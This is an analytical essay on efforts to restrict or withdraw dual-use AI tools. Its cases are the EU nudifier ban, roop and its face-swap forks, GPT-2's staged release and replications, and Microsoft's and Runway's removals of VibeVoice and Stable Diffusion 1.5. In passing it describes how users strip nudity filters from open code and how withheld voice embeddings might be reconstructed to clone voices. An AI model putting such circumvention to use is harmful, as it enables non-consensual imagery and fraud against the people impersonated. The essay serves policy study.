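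On the ban's first afternoon, nine of the ten leading sites were still online in the EU. The other, which operated under Estonian law, seemed to have gone. One day is too short to judge a ban, and the European Commission had already asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were stopping the spread of such tools. Enforcement will be difficult because, according to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), most of the harm comes from small sites, often based offshore, while the EU's strictest platform duties apply only to the largest companies. The paper also called for the rules to cover misuse of open-weight models, which people can run without any website.

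### The exit or the exposure

The press article had a much larger effect than the makers' withdrawal. It took the app from a few sales a month to about 95,000 users, and it led to the shutdown. It is uncertain whether women would have been safer without the article, because the app might have spread more slowly but for longer, with nobody pressing GitHub or Discord to act.

The makers' exit may have helped briefly. After 27 June, anyone who wanted the app had to find a pirated copy, and some copies contained malware, which probably put off some of the less skilled users. That obstacle lasted about two weeks, until the bot became available, which was easier to use than the original app. The successors also dropped the makers' few restraints, which were the price and the "fake" label. Crackers would probably have removed both even if the makers had stayed, so little of this loss is due to the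 exit.

Alberto was largely right that someone else would build such an app, though he had made it easier by giving them one to copy. His app had less influence on the later market. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, today's services typically build on general-purpose image models that anyone can download, which did not exist in 2019. The laws also came much later. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits the EU ban to the work of Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament. The ban took effect more than seven years after DeepNude closed and less than a year after the Grok scandal.

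## roop: a face-swapping project closed by its founder

Roop was a face-swapping program with harmless uses and a filter against nudity, whereas DeepNude, which its makers also closed, existed only to undress women. A programmer who uses the name s0md3v closed roop in 2023 after one of the project's own developers broke his trust. The code stayed online, and other people built several programs from it, only some of which kept the filter.

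### One photograph, no training

Older deepfake programs usually required the user to collect many pictures of both people and train a neural network on them. The security company ID R&D needed two days of training to make a convincing fake with one such program, DeepFaceLive, according to Biometric Update's *Free face swap tool goes to number one on GitHub* (2024).

s0md3v published roop on 28 May 2023. Users needed only a video and one photograph of the new face. They didn't have to train a model because roop used inswapper, which InsightFace, a face-analysis project, had already trained. Inswapper had learned from a huge collection of faces how a face changes with angle, light and expression.

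The program splits the video into frames and finds the faces in each one. It turns the photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the person's features. Inswapper takes the embedding and a 128-pixel-wide crop of each face, and produces a crop with the photographed person's features but the original pose and expression. The program pastes this back into the frame, sharpens it with a second model if the user wants, and joins the frames into a video again.

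### A filter, a breach of trust and two notices

A built-in check stopped roop from working on nude images. On the project's page, *Roop*, s0md3v told users to obey the law, get consent from anyone whose face they used, and label the results as deepfakes. He put the same check into a second version, an add-on for the image generator Stable Diffusion, and wrote in *sd-webui-roop* that he might shut the project down or add watermarks if the law required it.

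These safeguards were modest. The nudity check could not detect whether the person in the photograph had consented, so a fully clothed fake made without consent would pass. The rules on consent and labelling relied on users' honesty. Because the code was open, users could also remove the check.

s0md3v closed roop for reasons unrelated to the filter. While he was taking a break from the project in July and August 2023, a developer with write access (permission to change the project directly) added what s0md3v called a "problematic video" to the documentation. It stayed there for two weeks, until someone contacted s0md3v about it. He called this "a complete breach of trust" and wrote that he had neither the interest nor the time to oversee software "with such ethical issues".

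So the immediate problem was supervision. Requiring a second person to approve every change would probably have caught the video, and s0md3v could have looked for someone he still trusted to run the project. But he would then have had to keep supervising the people he let in, and he no longer wanted that job.

A shorter notice was on the project's page by May 2025, when Ecosyste.ms recorded it. In it, s0md3v wrote that he did not have the interest or time to oversee "the development of this software". He did not mention the video, the breach of trust or ethics. The longer notice is probably the earlier one, since it describes the events of that summer in detail. In both, he told people they could still use the program.

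Anyone who read only the second notice would think that a volunteer had lost interest in his hobby project. That weakens any signal effect, because other developers can't respond to an ethical objection they never hear about.

### What a maintainer can influence

How much s0md3v gave up by leaving depends on how much a maintainer can do about misuse. Widder and colleagues interviewed eleven people about an earlier deepfake project, and those people had thought about this question. The researchers chose the project as an extreme case because its leaders had taken an unusually public stand on ethics. With the leaders' permission, the researchers recruited volunteers through the project's chat server, interviewed each one separately for about an hour, mostly by video call, and sorted the transcripts by theme. The group included developers, moderators, and amateur and professional users. All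 were men, mostly from the United States and Europe, and half had spent two years or more with the project.

Eleven volunteers from one project can show how such people reason, but not how common the reasoning is.

Much of what they said concerned "Freedom 0", the free-software movement's name for the right to use a program for any purpose. The leader who regretted having "very limited control" had helped choose the licence that limited his control. By the time of the interviews, changing the licence would have been hard because it needed the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous. A moderator also thought that dropping open source would "kill the project", because it would lose free help and ideas.

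They applied their belief that the technology was inevitable even to election interference. One project leader, discussing the likelihood that someone had used the program to try to influence an election, said that without it they would have used another app. The developers of the other apps could say the same about his, and if they all reason this way, none of them will stop. Widder and colleagues similarly note that halting the technology would take a shared decision by many developers who do not coordinate with each other.

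Some participants compared the program to paint or Photoshop and put all the responsibility on the user. Others thought its design mattered, particularly how hard it was to use. One minor contributor guessed that the leaders kept it difficult on purpose, to deter people with bad intentions and little technical knowledge. Another participant expected the price of graphics hardware to keep convincing fakes rare "for some time still". This protection did not last long, because roop appeared less than a year after the study and needed one photograph and no training.

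The leaders still had some influence by refusing to help people make pornography, since more than 500 users were often online at once on the project's support channels. They also chose who joined the leadership. Refusing help matters most when a program is hard to run, because users then need advice to get it working. Roop was easier to use, but s0md3v still warned that installing it took technical skill and sent people to a chat server for help. He could therefore also have influenced users by refusing help, though to a lesser degree.

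### The successors

The first important fork began before s0md3v left. The developer C0untFloyd started roop-unleashed on 8 June 2023, eleven days after roop came out, and advertised it as "Uncensored Deepfakes for images and videos", according to Ecosyste.ms. Its page nevertheless asked users to get consent, label their deepfakes and avoid "illegal and unethical scenarios". C0untFloyd added batch processing, a webcam mode and many other features, and was still publishing updates in January 2025. *roop-unleashed-wip*, by adutchguy, describes a later fork of roop-unleashed with 3D pose matching and a mask that follows a moving face.

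Deep-Live-Cam became far better known. Kenneth Estanislao created its repository on 24 September 2023, within about two months of s0md3v's break. It swaps faces live on a webcam, again from a single photograph. In August 2024 it spread widely on social media and briefly topped GitHub's list of trending projects, as Biometric Update reported. By mid-November 2026 it had 98,186 stars and 85 code contributors, according to Ecosyste.ms. Estanislao and one other developer had made 69% of the changes.

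The project's stated policy is close to s0md3v's and repeats some of his wording. Its page, *Deep Live Cam*, describes a built-in check against nudity, graphic content and sensitive material such as war footage. Under the policy, Estanislao may close the project or add watermarks if the law requires it. The software still depends on opennsfw2, a package that estimates how likely a picture is to be pornographic. This is good evidence that the code for a nudity check has survived, but it does not show that the check is always switched on.

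Estanislao also had a repository called roop-cam, which he archived on 22 May 2024. He had forked it from nsfw-roop, according to *hacksider roop-cam Discussions*. NSFW stands for "not safe for work", so that project had probably removed the filter. If so, he had worked from unfiltered code and still adopted a policy against nudity for his main program.

But a nudity filter does not prevent impersonation on video calls, which live swapping makes easier. A successor can therefore keep the founder's safeguard and still add a danger that the safeguard was not designed for. In one earlier impersonation fraud, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred $25 million after criminals used a deepfake of his boss. Nobody has linked that case to Deep-Live-Cam.

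The third successor, FaceFusion, came from someone who had worked on roop with s0md3v. Product Hunt's *Henry Ruhs* identifies Ruhs as its creator. FaceFusion is free and runs on the user's own computer, but people who do not want to set it up themselves can pay once for a ready-made installer, which removes one of the remaining technical obstacles. The program also blocks sexual content. Its *FAQ* explains that it may stop after analysing a file because "We don't allow NSFW content due to ethical considerations."

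A fourth program, ReActor, descends from s0md3v's add-on for Stable Diffusion. Its developer, Gourieff, at first advertised it as having no filter, arguing that mature people could judge for themselves and that a filter would not help the others, though this later changed.

| Program | Main developer | Stated policy on sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| roop | s0md3v | Built-in check against nudity |
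| roop-unleashed | C0untFloyd | "Uncensored", with a request to act legally and ethically |
| Deep-Live-Cam | Kenneth Estanislao | Built-in check against nudity and graphic content |
| FaceFusion | Henry Ruhs | Not allowed |
| ReActor, at first | Gourieff | No filter |
| ReActor, later | Gourieff | Nudity detector |

The projects' popularity is harder to compare than their policies. GitHub users star a project to bookmark it or show approval, but they may never install it, and people can download the code without starring it. Deep-Live-Cam's total must include many people who had just seen it in the news. Roop had 29,760 stars in May 2025, and roop-unleashed had 2,416 at the end of 2024. The successor with a stated filter drew much more attention than the uncensored one. Stars don't measure how much each was used for abuse, though, and a less popular program without a filter could easily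 account for more sexual images than a more popular one with a filter.

### Pressure from the host and the supplier

Gourieff added a filter to ReActor to comply with GitHub's rules. ComfyDeploy's *How comfyui-reactor-node works in ComfyUI* shows that Gourieff described the new version as "based on blocked ReActor" and listed among its changes a nudity detector "to not violate GitHub rules". Gourieff had argued against filters in principle, so a change of mind is an unlikely explanation.

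The relevant rule is probably one that GitHub proposed in April 2024. It bans projects that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" the use of synthetic media to make intimate images of people without their consent. GitHub modelled it on its malware policy, which lets researchers share dangerous code for study but bans hosting actively harmful projects. In the public comments on the proposal, one person objected that anyone who wanted deepfakes would find them elsewhere, while the rule would endanger legal uses.

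The rule took effect that May, according to *An Ecosystem of Exploitation* by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which had campaigned against GitHub. GitHub then removed several repositories, including that of DeepFaceLab, a popular deepfake program whose page sent users to the pornography site MrDeepfakes. Two years earlier, the leaders interviewed by Widder and colleagues had complained that it was unfair for GitHub to put their project behind a login wall while a rival that linked to a porn site seemed to face no restrictions.

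Enforcement remained uneven. C0untFloyd was still advertising "Uncensored Deepfakes" on GitHub in January 2025, more than seven months after the rule came in. Enforcement may also depend more on the wording of a project's page than on what the program can do, since a developer can delete the word "uncensored" without changing the code.

InsightFace had a different kind of leverage, because most of these programs depend on its model, inswapper. It built sharper versions but decided not to release them for ethical reasons, according to FaceFusion's *FAQ*. Other developers worked around this. FaceFusion added a "pixel boost" option to improve the swapped faces, and a volunteer project called ReSwapper trained an alternative model with output up to 256 pixels wide. Gourieff welcomed ReSwapper but thought inswapper still produced the best likeness. By withholding the better models, InsightFace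 probably delayed an improvement that outsiders could only partly replace, since they had no published version to copy.

Nobody had to replace roop in that way, because its code was public and C0untFloyd had been extending it for months. The replacement share for s0md3v's future work was therefore close to 1. His departure also did little to loosen restraints, since the best-known successor kept his policy on nudity and roop-unleashed had diverged from roop before he quit. If he had stayed, he might have kept a live webcam mode out of the official version, but C0untFloyd and Estanislao could have built one in their forks. If he wanted fewer people to make sexual images with his code, he would probably have achieved more by publicly pressing GitHub to act against the unfiltered forks, which he could have done whether he stayed or left.

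## GPT-2: a language model released in stages

Like InsightFace, OpenAI has held back a model over ethical concerns. It announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, in February 2019 but held back the full version for almost nine months. OpenAI did not have to worry about outside copies, as a company that deletes a released model does. But other people could build their own version, so the restriction could last only until one of them published it.

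### From February to November 2019

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It writes by predicting a word, adding it to the text and repeating. When OpenAI gave it an opening about unicorns in the Andes, it continued the story with a made-up expert from the University of La Paz. Getting a good passage usually took a few tries.

OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use models like GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It therefore published only the smallest of four versions and withheld the training data, the training code and the larger models' weights. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many groups could initially publish such a model,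 and to give people time to discuss the consequences.

In May, OpenAI named the policy "staged release", which meant publishing larger versions one at a time and checking the effects after each. Meanwhile, other developers were building similar models.

| Date in 2019 | Developer | Parameters | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | OpenAI | 124 million | Smallest GPT-2 |
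| May | OpenAI | 355 million | Second GPT-2 |
| Late May | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Several sizes | Training code and smaller versions of Grover, a model that writes fake news |
| 20 August | OpenAI | 774 million | Third GPT-2 |
| 22 August | Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen | 1.5 billion | OpenGPT-2, a replication of the full model |
| September | Salesforce | 1.6 billion | CTRL, a model whose style users can choose |
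| September | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | 1.5 billion | Largest Grover |
| 5 November | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | Full GPT-2 |

When OpenAI published the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no cases of it. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, so its report is weak evidence that nobody misused the model.

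OpenAI's research partners had studied how people might misuse GPT-2. The Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. By this measure, the full model was only slightly more convincing than the 774-million version that OpenAI had published in August, so the last stage held back very little.

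### Caution or publicity

The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative reaction among academics who work on language. They argued that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only to get into the news. OpenAI had added to this suspicion by letting a few journalists try the full model before it published the research, as the digital rights group EFF noted.

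In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews, Shevlane explains why this charge is hard for any lab to escape. A lab that calls its model newly dangerous is also claiming an advance, and academics already felt that company labs took too much credit.

His interviews partly support the critics, since OpenAI did want attention, at least for the idea of cautious publication. A senior OpenAI employee told him that fear of misuse was one motive, but that the decision was also "a symbolic thing". Staff wanted to change how the field published its work before the stakes became high. They also expected Google to publish something similar soon, and wanted to shape the discussion first. Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intent but told MIT Technology Review that he wondered "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The Gradient's *OpenAI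 Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make.

### Two replications

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June 2019 that he had replicated the largest GPT-2. He planned to publish it on 1 July unless someone changed his mind. The work took him about 200 hours, and Google gave him free computing that he valued at around $43,000. He told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had published was "basically 80% of what you need". He also said OpenAI's secrecy had made the project more tempting.

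Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, who later co-founded Anthropic, called Leahy together with two of GPT-2's developers. Clark described how governments might use such a model for disinformation, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. He then heard a different argument from Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the safety of very advanced AI. Shlegeris thought GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that it was important for AI developers to get used to letting each other take time over safety before anyone built something truly dangerous. This convinced Leahy at once, because he did not want to become famous as the first person to break that norm.

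His model was also much worse than the original. In *Addendum*, Leahy compared the two on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. On one test GPT-2 scored 8.63, roughly as if it were choosing among nine equally likely words, while his model scored 109.47. He thought his model was probably less dangerous than even the smallest GPT-2. He held it back anyway because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model, and because publishing it would have undermined his argument.

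In *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called Leahy's decision to withhold the model "purely symbolic" and suspected that respectful attention from prestigious people had swayed him. The post's author replied that Leahy had not changed his mind after an hour with the most prestigious of them. That reply is a good defense of his motives, but the commenter was right that withholding such a weak model protected almost nobody.

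Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their own version of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, gives two reasons for publishing. The first is that many others could do the same, since two students with no experience of language modelling had managed it. The second is that such models were the best tool for detecting text written by other models. They adapted Grover's published code and estimated that one training run cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. Their model was slightly worse than the full GPT-2 on most tests but better than OpenAI's 774-million-parameter version.

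Google again supplied the computing, which helped the students undo a restriction set by its competitor OpenAI. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted to show off its own chips before NVIDIA, a rival chipmaker, made such models easy to train, but had asked the students to release their model quietly.

To train OpenGPT-2, the students had built OpenWebText, a public imitation of OpenAI's secret training data. In February 2023 people downloaded it about 1.2 million times from Hugging Face, more than any of the site's other 20,000 open datasets, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Facebook had used it to build a model called RoBERTa, and OpenAI based its detector for text generated by GPT-2 on that model.

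The students published their model 189 days after OpenAI's announcement. For the remaining 75 days before the full release, anyone could download a nearly equivalent model while OpenAI withheld its own. Shevlane puts the delay at four to seven months and considers the policy a partial success.

### Leahy and EleutherAI

In July 2020 Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that builds language models and publishes their weights. Its models included GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. Leahy has said that EleutherAI never aimed to publish everything, though these releases look like a reversal of his decision in 2019. Under him, the group avoided releasing models more capable than any existing ones, and it delayed or withheld some findings. GPT-NeoX-20B had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2 that OpenAI had finished two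 years earlier.

Leahy was more worried by companies that built models more capable than any before them. He told Shevlane that by showing how well larger models worked, OpenAI had done "potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone has done". A weakness of his rule is that an open model can be less capable than the best closed one and still give someone a tool without safeguards that they could not otherwise have used.

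Leahy stopped leading EleutherAI after founding Conjecture, an AI safety company that does not release its models by default. He said that this did not reflect a deep change in his views on open publication, so he left for a new job rather than in protest. EleutherAI became a non-profit institute in 2023, with Stella Biderman as executive director, and kept publishing open models. Leahy ran Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, which campaigns against the risk of human extinction from AI, according to the Wikipedia article *Connor Leahy*.

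### The unilateralist's curse

Leahy nearly overturned OpenAI's decision on his own. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this kind of situation in a 2016 paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several well-meaning parties can each publish a model, and each estimates whether publishing would do more good than harm. Some will misjudge it. The model becomes public if even one party publishes it, so the most optimistic party decides for everyone. The more parties there are, the more likely one of them is to be far too optimistic. The philosophers propose that each party should give weight to the others' judgements instead of acting only on its own.

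If N parties each publish independently with probability p, the model stays withheld with probability (1 − p)^N. With ten parties at 10% each, this is 0.9^10, or about 35%. For the chance of staying withheld to reach 90%, each party's probability of publishing would have to fall to about 1%.

Honest mistakes are enough to produce such numbers. Suppose publishing would do one unit of net harm, and each party's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit. Each party then has a 16% chance of wrongly expecting a benefit. With ten parties, the chance that at least one publishes is 82%.

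Under this formula, one party usually achieves little by withdrawing. If ten parties each have a 10% chance of releasing the model and one drops out, the chance that the model stays withheld rises only from 35% to 39%.

Several parties could have published a model like GPT-2. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it. But the parties didn't decide independently. Hugging Face, then a chatbot company, trained its own version and promised not to release a bigger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs also followed OpenAI's schedule, although it thought the danger was overstated. When parties follow each other's restraint, a model can stay withheld longer than the formula predicts. If all ten parties shared a single decision with a 10% chance of publication, the model would stay withheld 90% of the time. Parties can also follow each other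 in publishing. The Grover team released its largest model because similar ones were already out.

The actors also differed in how likely they were to publish. A company has managers who can block a release and press officers who worry about headlines, while a student can act alone. Suppose nine companies each have a 2% chance of publishing and one student has a 60% chance. The chance that nobody publishes is then 33%, and it rises to 83% if someone persuades the student not to. OpenAI did well to call Leahy. It missed a similar chance with Gokaslan and Cohen, who sent technical questions to GPT-2's developers and got no reply. However, they had not told OpenAI's policy staff that they planned to publish.

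The curse is only a problem if publishing is a mistake. If GPT-2 caused little harm, the students were right to publish and the cautious parties were wrong. The formula also treats a model as either withheld or published, but OpenAI only wanted to delay publication.

### Influence on later releases

Some of GPT-2's influence is well documented. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs both cited OpenAI's policy when they held back their models. Rowan Zellers, Grover's lead developer, did not think his largest model was dangerous, but told Shevlane that publishing it immediately might "rub people the wrong way". In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit where companies discuss common standards, hosted a dinner about publishing risky research. The guests did not agree on a rule, but one of them, who had designed a major lab's publication review, left eager to explore adding a check for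 malicious uses. OpenAI also joined the Partnership's project on publication norms and offered other developers recommendations in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

The link is less certain in other cases. Microsoft announced a 17-billion-parameter model in early 2020 but did not publish its weights. The senior OpenAI employee attributed this to worries about machine-written text, but Shevlane could not interview the developers. NeurIPS introduced its broader impacts rule, which prompted Redmon's tweet, a year after GPT-2, but the timing does not prove that GPT-2 led to the rule.

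OpenAI changed its method with GPT-3, which it offered from June 2020 through an API, a service that runs the model on the company's computers and answers requests over the internet. Shevlane considers this a natural progression from staged release that gave the company more control over misuse. But the service began as an internal research tool, and OpenAI turned it into a product partly to make money. OpenAI also kept control for longer than it had with GPT-2. By February 2022, about two years after it trained GPT-3, nobody had published an open equivalent. Shevlane attributes this to the cost and engineering skill needed to build one, which suggests that expense deterred others more than a norm against publishing did.

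Labs still hold models back. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because the model was so good at finding security flaws (Schneier, 2026). The US government has also asked OpenAI to stagger a release because of security concerns (The Information, *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*). Both measures resemble OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, but concern about hacking could have led to them without that example.

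### What a delay buys in 2026

Willison (2024) writes in *GPT-2 five years later* that by June 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. Holding back a model can therefore at best delay public access to similar capabilities, and several groups now measure that delay. They take an open-weight model's score on a set of tests and calculate how long ago a closed model first reached it.

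In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculates that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. The best open model for cybersecurity tasks trailed by six to seven months in October 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the gap at four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

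The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train a model to do well on questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

A company that keeps its weights private can therefore expect a few months before open models match its own, or less if a competitor publishes sooner. It might gain more time by giving the public no access at all, because competitors can train models on the answers of any model they can query.

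When open models catch up, they may lack the original's safeguards. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model only a few months behind its closed competitors, on offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that open models had caught up enough to leave little point in arguing over access to Mythos. But a lead of a few months can still be valuable if defenders can use the withheld model to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good one. AISI has warned, according to The Decoder, that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare.

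Suppose, with invented numbers, that a software company needs 60 days to find and fix a flaw, and most of its users take another 60 days to install the update. If the company gets access to a new closed model on the first day, those users are protected by day 120. If attackers can download an equally capable model after a lag of six months, the users are protected about two months before then. If the lag is 93 days, the protection comes almost four weeks too late.

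A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw is. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who use AI to find more flaws therefore also need to deliver fixes faster.

Machine-written text is harder to defend against because no software update can fix it. During the nine-month staged release, OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full GPT-2's output, but it thought a system for everyday use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Outside researchers had little chance to build a better one because OpenAI had shared the full model with only four partner institutions. Zellers thought this was the policy's worst fault, because researchers who could not study the model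 could not prepare for attackers who built their own.

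## VibeVoice and Stable Diffusion 1.5: companies delete released models

Unlike OpenAI, which held GPT-2 back before outsiders had the full model, Microsoft and the New York company Runway tried to withdraw models that anyone could already download. In 2025 Microsoft removed most of VibeVoice, a speech generator, ten days after publishing it. A year earlier, Runway had deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator from 2022. In both cases, other people soon put the same weights back online.

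### A model that copies voices

Microsoft released VibeVoice on 25 August 2025, according to the project's GitHub page, *VibeVoice* (2025). The model turns a written script into a conversation of up to 90 minutes between as many as four speakers, and it imitates each speaker's voice from a recording the user supplies. This is useful for making podcasts, but it also lets a user generate speech in the voice of someone who never agreed to it.

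Long recordings are hard to generate because digital audio contains so much data, here 24,000 samples a second. A component called a tokenizer compresses the audio to 7.5 frames a second, so a 90-minute conversation becomes 40,500 frames, few enough for a language model to process at once. The language model follows the script and the turns of the conversation. A smaller network then generates each frame's acoustic detail by starting with random noise and refining it.

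Microsoft published VibeVoice in two sizes, named after the 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters of the language models inside them. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's VibeVoice is a new AI podcast model*, VibeVoice beat commercial systems from Google and ElevenLabs in a test with 24 listeners, and the larger version scored best.

Microsoft had anticipated misuse. Its original documentation, which survives on a re-upload page titled *VibeVoice*, describes a spoken disclaimer and an inaudible watermark in every audio file. It prohibits imitating a real person without recorded consent, presenting generated audio as genuine, and changing a voice live during a call. Microsoft also listed request logging as a safeguard, but it could log only requests that reached its own servers. Someone running the model on their own computer could ignore the rules and try to remove the disclaimer and watermark.

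### What Microsoft removed and what it left

On 4 September Microsoft took down the GitHub repository and deleted the larger model from Hugging Face, according to *VibeVoice* (2025), a backup of the code that a user posted that day. The repository returned on 5 September without its code. In a notice, Microsoft wrote that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but it did not describe those uses. Users of the forum Hacker News guessed that they involved scams or pornography.

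| Part of VibeVoice | September 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-speech code | Removed | Not restored by Microsoft |
| Larger model (7B) | Deleted | Not restored by Microsoft, but available as re-uploads |
| Smaller model (1.5B) | Left online | Still on Microsoft's Hugging Face page in August |
| Online demo | Removed | Still disabled in May |
| GitHub page | Returned without the code | In use for newer speech models |

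Microsoft first wrote in its notice that it had disabled the repository "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible", and ivanrdg's copy of *VibeVoice* (2025) preserves that wording from December. By May 2026 Microsoft had changed the notice, still dated 5 September 2025, to say only that it had removed the text-to-speech code. The mention of a possible return was gone, although it remained in a copy of the project's separate website. The change may be innocent, since Microsoft was by then using the repository for other models and could hardly call it disabled. Microsoft could also never have met the original condition, because no company can make misuse of a downloadable model impossible.

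It is harder to explain why Microsoft withdrew its code and its best model but kept distributing a smaller, weaker one. In August 2026, its *VibeVoice-1.5B* page still offered the weights, and the files had not changed since the original upload. This model has the same dangerous ability to clone a voice from a recording, and a user only had to get the code from somebody else to run it.

### Copies on the same day

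On 4 September, the day of the removal, volunteers set up a fork to keep the code available. Of the additions listed on the fork's page (vibevoice-community, 2025), the most important is an unofficial tool for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. Users can use it to adapt VibeVoice to another language or a particular voice. The volunteers kept voice cloning and included a setting to switch it off, but the setting doesn't stop a user who wants to clone a voice.

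A user called aoi-ot posted an early copy of the larger model's weights to Hugging Face, and others duplicated it. By August 2026 there was also a version for Transformers, a standard software library for running AI models. Bezzam's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)* gives instructions for cloning a voice and training the model further. Training code and a Transformers version had both been on the project's to-do list before the removal, so outsiders were now doing work Microsoft had planned to do itself.

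This had already happened to Microsoft with WizardLM-2, which was online for only a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. VibeVoice's larger model had been online for nine days.

The copying was legal because Microsoft had released VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which allows republication and has no revocation clause. Microsoft also wrote in the documentation that the release was not "licensed" for impersonation without consent, a limit that the MIT licence does not contain. A court might have to decide which text governs a user who clones a voice, but neither text banned the fork or the re-uploads. The person who posted one copy, *VibeVoice 7B*, invited any rights holder who disagreed about the licence to file a takedown request with Hugging Face.

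Microsoft also owns GitHub, and a commenter on Hacker News warned that it could delete any copies there. Microsoft did not delete the main fork, and volunteers were still adding features to it in December 2025.

### A safer design for the next model

On 3 December 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice-Realtime, a small model that starts speaking about 300 milliseconds after receiving text. That speed would be useful for telephone fraud, and this time Microsoft limited users to voices it had already converted into numerical embeddings, instead of letting them supply a recording. Anyone who wants a different voice has to ask the team.

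Microsoft released *VibeVoice Realtime 0.5B* without the acoustic tokenizer so that users could not create their own embeddings, according to the documentation included in Jinstudio's copy. This is a stronger safeguard than a rule or a watermark because users lack a component needed for cloning. The volunteers who run the community fork added support for the new model within a day, but told users that it could not clone voices "for now".

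The protection may not last. One Hacker News commenter claimed that people can easily recreate missing voice embeddings in such models by starting with an arbitrary embedding and adjusting it until the model's output matches a recording of the target. The commenter didn't demonstrate this on VibeVoice, but the attack is plausible, though it would need more skill than uploading a sound file.

The withdrawal probably influenced this design, though Microsoft has not confirmed it. A small streaming model was already on the way before September, and Microsoft gave faster speech as a second reason for supplying ready-made embeddings. But it had not removed the tokenizer from either of the earlier models. If the misuse discovered in September prompted Microsoft to remove it this time, the episode mainly benefited the company's next release.

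### No sign that misuse fell

Microsoft has given no figures for misuse before or after September 2025. A bank, for instance, could have had recordings of fraudulent calls checked for the watermark, and a fall in matches might have shown that the removal worked. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026) links easy voice cloning to more sophisticated telephone fraud, but does not show how much of that fraud involved VibeVoice.

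The removal inconvenienced some users, who complained on Microsoft's Hugging Face page about broken links and asked where the larger model had gone. People with little technical skill may have given up. Others could follow a link to the fork, keep using the 1.5B model, or switch to a rival such as Resemble AI's Chatterbox, an open model that already ran on an ordinary graphics card when VibeVoice came out. Successors replaced Microsoft's distribution almost at once, so the replacement share was close to 1 for anyone willing to search.

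Microsoft's withdrawal removed a small restraint on misuse. The company had promised to update the repository if it received reports of harmful behaviour, and it gave up that role when it removed the code. The volunteers' training tool also made it easier to produce a convincing copy of one person's voice. The volunteers might have written the tool anyway, since the model was open and Microsoft intended to publish training code.

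### Runway and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway deleted a much more widely used model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, which it had built with funding from Stability AI. Anyone could download the model and generate pictures from a written description. People were using it to make sexual images of children, and Stanford researchers had found links to real abuse images in its training data. In the month before the removal, users downloaded it from Hugging Face more than 6 million times, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024).

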